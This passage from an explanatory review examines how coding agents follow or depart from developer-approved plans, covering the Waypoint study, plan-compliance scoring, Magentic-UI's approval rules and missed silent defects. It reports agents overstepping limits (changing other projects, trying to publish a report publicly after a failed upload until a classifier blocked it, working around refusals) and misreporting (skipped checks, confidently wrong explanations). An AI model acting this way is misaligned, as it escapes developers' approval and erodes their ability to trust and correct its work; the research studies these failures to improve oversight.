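Over a third of the comments made with ordinary plan mode were about presentation or managing the agent, compared with about a tenth of those made with Waypoint. Requests about tests rose partly because Waypoint displays a list of acceptance tests and lets people change it. Even so, seven of the 32 sessions contained no comments or requests.

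#### More willing to proceed

Participants felt more in control with Waypoint (4.13 vs. 3.25 out of 5) and better able to judge the plan's assumptions (3.81 vs. 3.13). They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 vs. 3.38, p = 0.035), but this difference could easily be due to chance because the researchers tested many questionnaire items separately.

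Participants' scores on a three-question comprehension quiz didn't differ significantly between the two systems, and neither did their ratings of how well they understood each plan. But when asked to compare the systems directly, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint had given them a better understanding of what the agent would do. The quiz was a weak test of this, since only one question was about the plan and the other two were about the existing program.

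Unlike the experiments by He, Ghosh and their colleagues, this one had no deliberately planted errors, so it can't show whether Waypoint helps people reject a bad plan.

#### What the agents carried out

All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required features. Another 16 that agents produced without a plan also passed, so the tests were too easy to show any benefit from planning. One agent passed every test even though it implemented only the server part of its approved plan and left out the web and mobile changes.

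The researchers therefore traced the specific changes that participants had got into their plans during review. The agents carried out 31 of 33 changes with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with ordinary plan mode. In one failure, the developer had asked for an approach that avoided changing 83 places in the program individually. The agent created the shared module in the approved plan, but connected only one of those places to it and added separate filters across 34 files. Another developer's plan ended with checking the finished work against every requirement, but the agent never did this.

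This comparison is only descriptive. The two sets of changes differed in size and content, and one person could contribute several. Six of the seven failures with ordinary plan mode involved tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. Waypoint tells the agent to run the acceptance tests and record the results, so the improvement may come more from those instructions than from the review.

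The agents also took longer with Waypoint (21.7 minutes per implementation, compared with 15.0) and cost more ($4.15, compared with $3.29), but they added an average of 7.6 test cases instead of 3.3. Most participants thought the system was worth using for large or risky changes, though one participant would still choose ordinary plan mode for a small bug fix.

### Why approval doesn't bind the agent

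An approved plan is only part of the text that a language-model agent uses to choose each action. The rest includes error messages, file contents and the agent's own earlier reasoning. As this material accumulates, the plan may have less influence, and usually nothing forces the agent to return to it.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely agents follow instructed plans in 21,120 attempts to fix problems in real programs. (Felder and colleagues cite a count of 16,991 for the same study.) The standard plan had four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and test the fix. The researchers scored each attempt as

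compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned stages that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it began in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of work that aren't in the plan. If the plan has four stages and the agent only finds the code and fixes it, its coverage is 0.5, its order score is 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its compliance is 0.63. An agent that does all four stages but writes the test before looking at the code has a compliance of 0.91.

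The four models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test, especially on easier problems. Devstral-small followed the stages in order but also ran existing tests that the plan didn't mention. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often left stages out or changed their order.

Some of the agents' apparent plan-following was their default behavior. Without a plan in the instructions, Devstral-small still followed most of the standard workflow, and GPT-5 mini followed part of it. When the researchers changed the plan to put the reproduction test after the fix, Devstral-small still mostly wrote the test first. If agents treat a developer's approved plan the same way, they are most likely to drop the unusual steps, which may be the ones the developer added. The missing final check in the Waypoint experiment would fit this pattern.

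Departing from a plan can sometimes help. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, but each fixed some that it had failed to fix with the plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the agent with the plan had written a faulty reproduction test and kept trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug, though the researchers suspect it may have seen the solution in training.

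Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, but it clearly raised compliance with the plan for only one of them, DeepSeek-V3. The reminders may therefore also help in some other way, such as by keeping the agent focused on the task.

These models are small or fairly old, and the plan was a general workflow that no developer had reviewed for the specific task. The scoring is also lenient. A stage counts as done once any action of the right kind appears, so a useless test earns the same credit as a good one. The study therefore shows that agents can depart systematically from their instructions, but it doesn't measure how often a current agent departs from a plan that somebody has approved.

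#### Within permission but outside the plan

An agent can stay within its permission settings and still do something the developer never agreed to. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and tried a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected those refusals.

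Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. Someone who had approved the internal upload would very likely not have approved making the report public.

Developers could look for such changes in the agent's written reasoning. However, 42 per cent of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they sometimes skip it or stop reading early because of limited time, tiredness or too much information. The reasoning can also be wrong. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that about 10 per cent of the time, the agent very confidently gave the wrong reason for something it had done.

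### Asking again when the plan changes

Felder and colleagues propose keeping a record for every commitment in an approved plan. Each record would link to evidence that the agent kept the commitment, or show where it didn't, and would separate the agent's own account from any independent check. In their experiment, the agents marked 161 acceptance criteria as complete, with evidence, and left 49 for a person to judge. Participants never saw these records, so it is still unknown whether the records would help a developer notice when an agent departs from the plan.

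They also argue that a change to the plan's scope, assumptions or evidence should require new approval. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built a similar rule into *Magentic-UI*, a Microsoft research prototype in which a coordinating agent directs others that browse the web, write code and handle files.

The coordinating agent first asks about anything unclear in the request, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps and must accept the plan before work starts. Before each new instruction, the agent considers whether the plan still works. If it doesn't, the agent writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. For example, if a product is no longer available, the agent can ask about a substitute.

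The system also checks individual actions, using labels that its developers assigned in advance:

| Can the action be undone? | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Uploading a file | The user has to approve it |
| Possibly not | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
| Always | Scrolling a page | The agent goes ahead |

A weakness of this design is that the coordinating agent decides when the plan needs changing. If it departs from the plan without detecting it, it won't ask for new approval. The user can watch and interrupt, but the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents.

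Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on several benchmarks. With GPT-4o, it completed 72.2 per cent of WebVoyager's 643 tasks on live websites. On two other benchmarks it matched the fully autonomous system it was based on, so the changes made for human involvement didn't seem to weaken the agent. But the researchers removed the user and switched off approvals for these tests, so the scores don't measure how well approval works. They studied the interaction separately, with simulated and real users.

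Asking for approval more often has a drawback if people stop reading the requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than either human approval of each action or an automated reviewer did.

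Salerno and colleagues suggest making each request more informative instead, for example by stating whether the user can undo the action and how. They also want users to be able to refuse a whole approach, not just a single action. A developer who refuses to let an agent read a password file may be ruling out only that file, or anything that requires the password.

Software can also check whether an agent departed from its plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) has a language model read the record of an agent's work, find the plan and score how closely the agent followed it. Its criteria allow for a revised plan when replanning was necessary. A revision could meet these criteria even if the developer would not have agreed to it.

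### Checking the finished work instead

Developers can miss problems in an agent's code, even though those who skim its plans often expect to catch them there. In the programming experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants readily dealt with visible failures, which came with a failed test and a comment pointing to the problem. But they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, which passed the automatic tests. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

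Most had made some effort to check. The researchers traced how far they got:

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted checking.)

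The largest loss came from checks that were too general. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the drop could be much smaller than it looks.

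Reviewing the plan gives developers a chance to write the missing test before the agent writes the code. If the plan for the billing program included "a charge and an equal refund must leave a total of zero", the defect would cause a test to fail instead of going unnoticed. The developer would still have to think of refunds, but could do so before seeing code that looks finished. The many requests about tests in the Waypoint experiment suggest that a suitable plan format encourages this, though the experiment didn't measure whether those tests caught any defects.

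The tests need checking too, since an agent that misunderstands the request could make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues would be willing to stop reading an agent's code if it passed every test, but only if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them.
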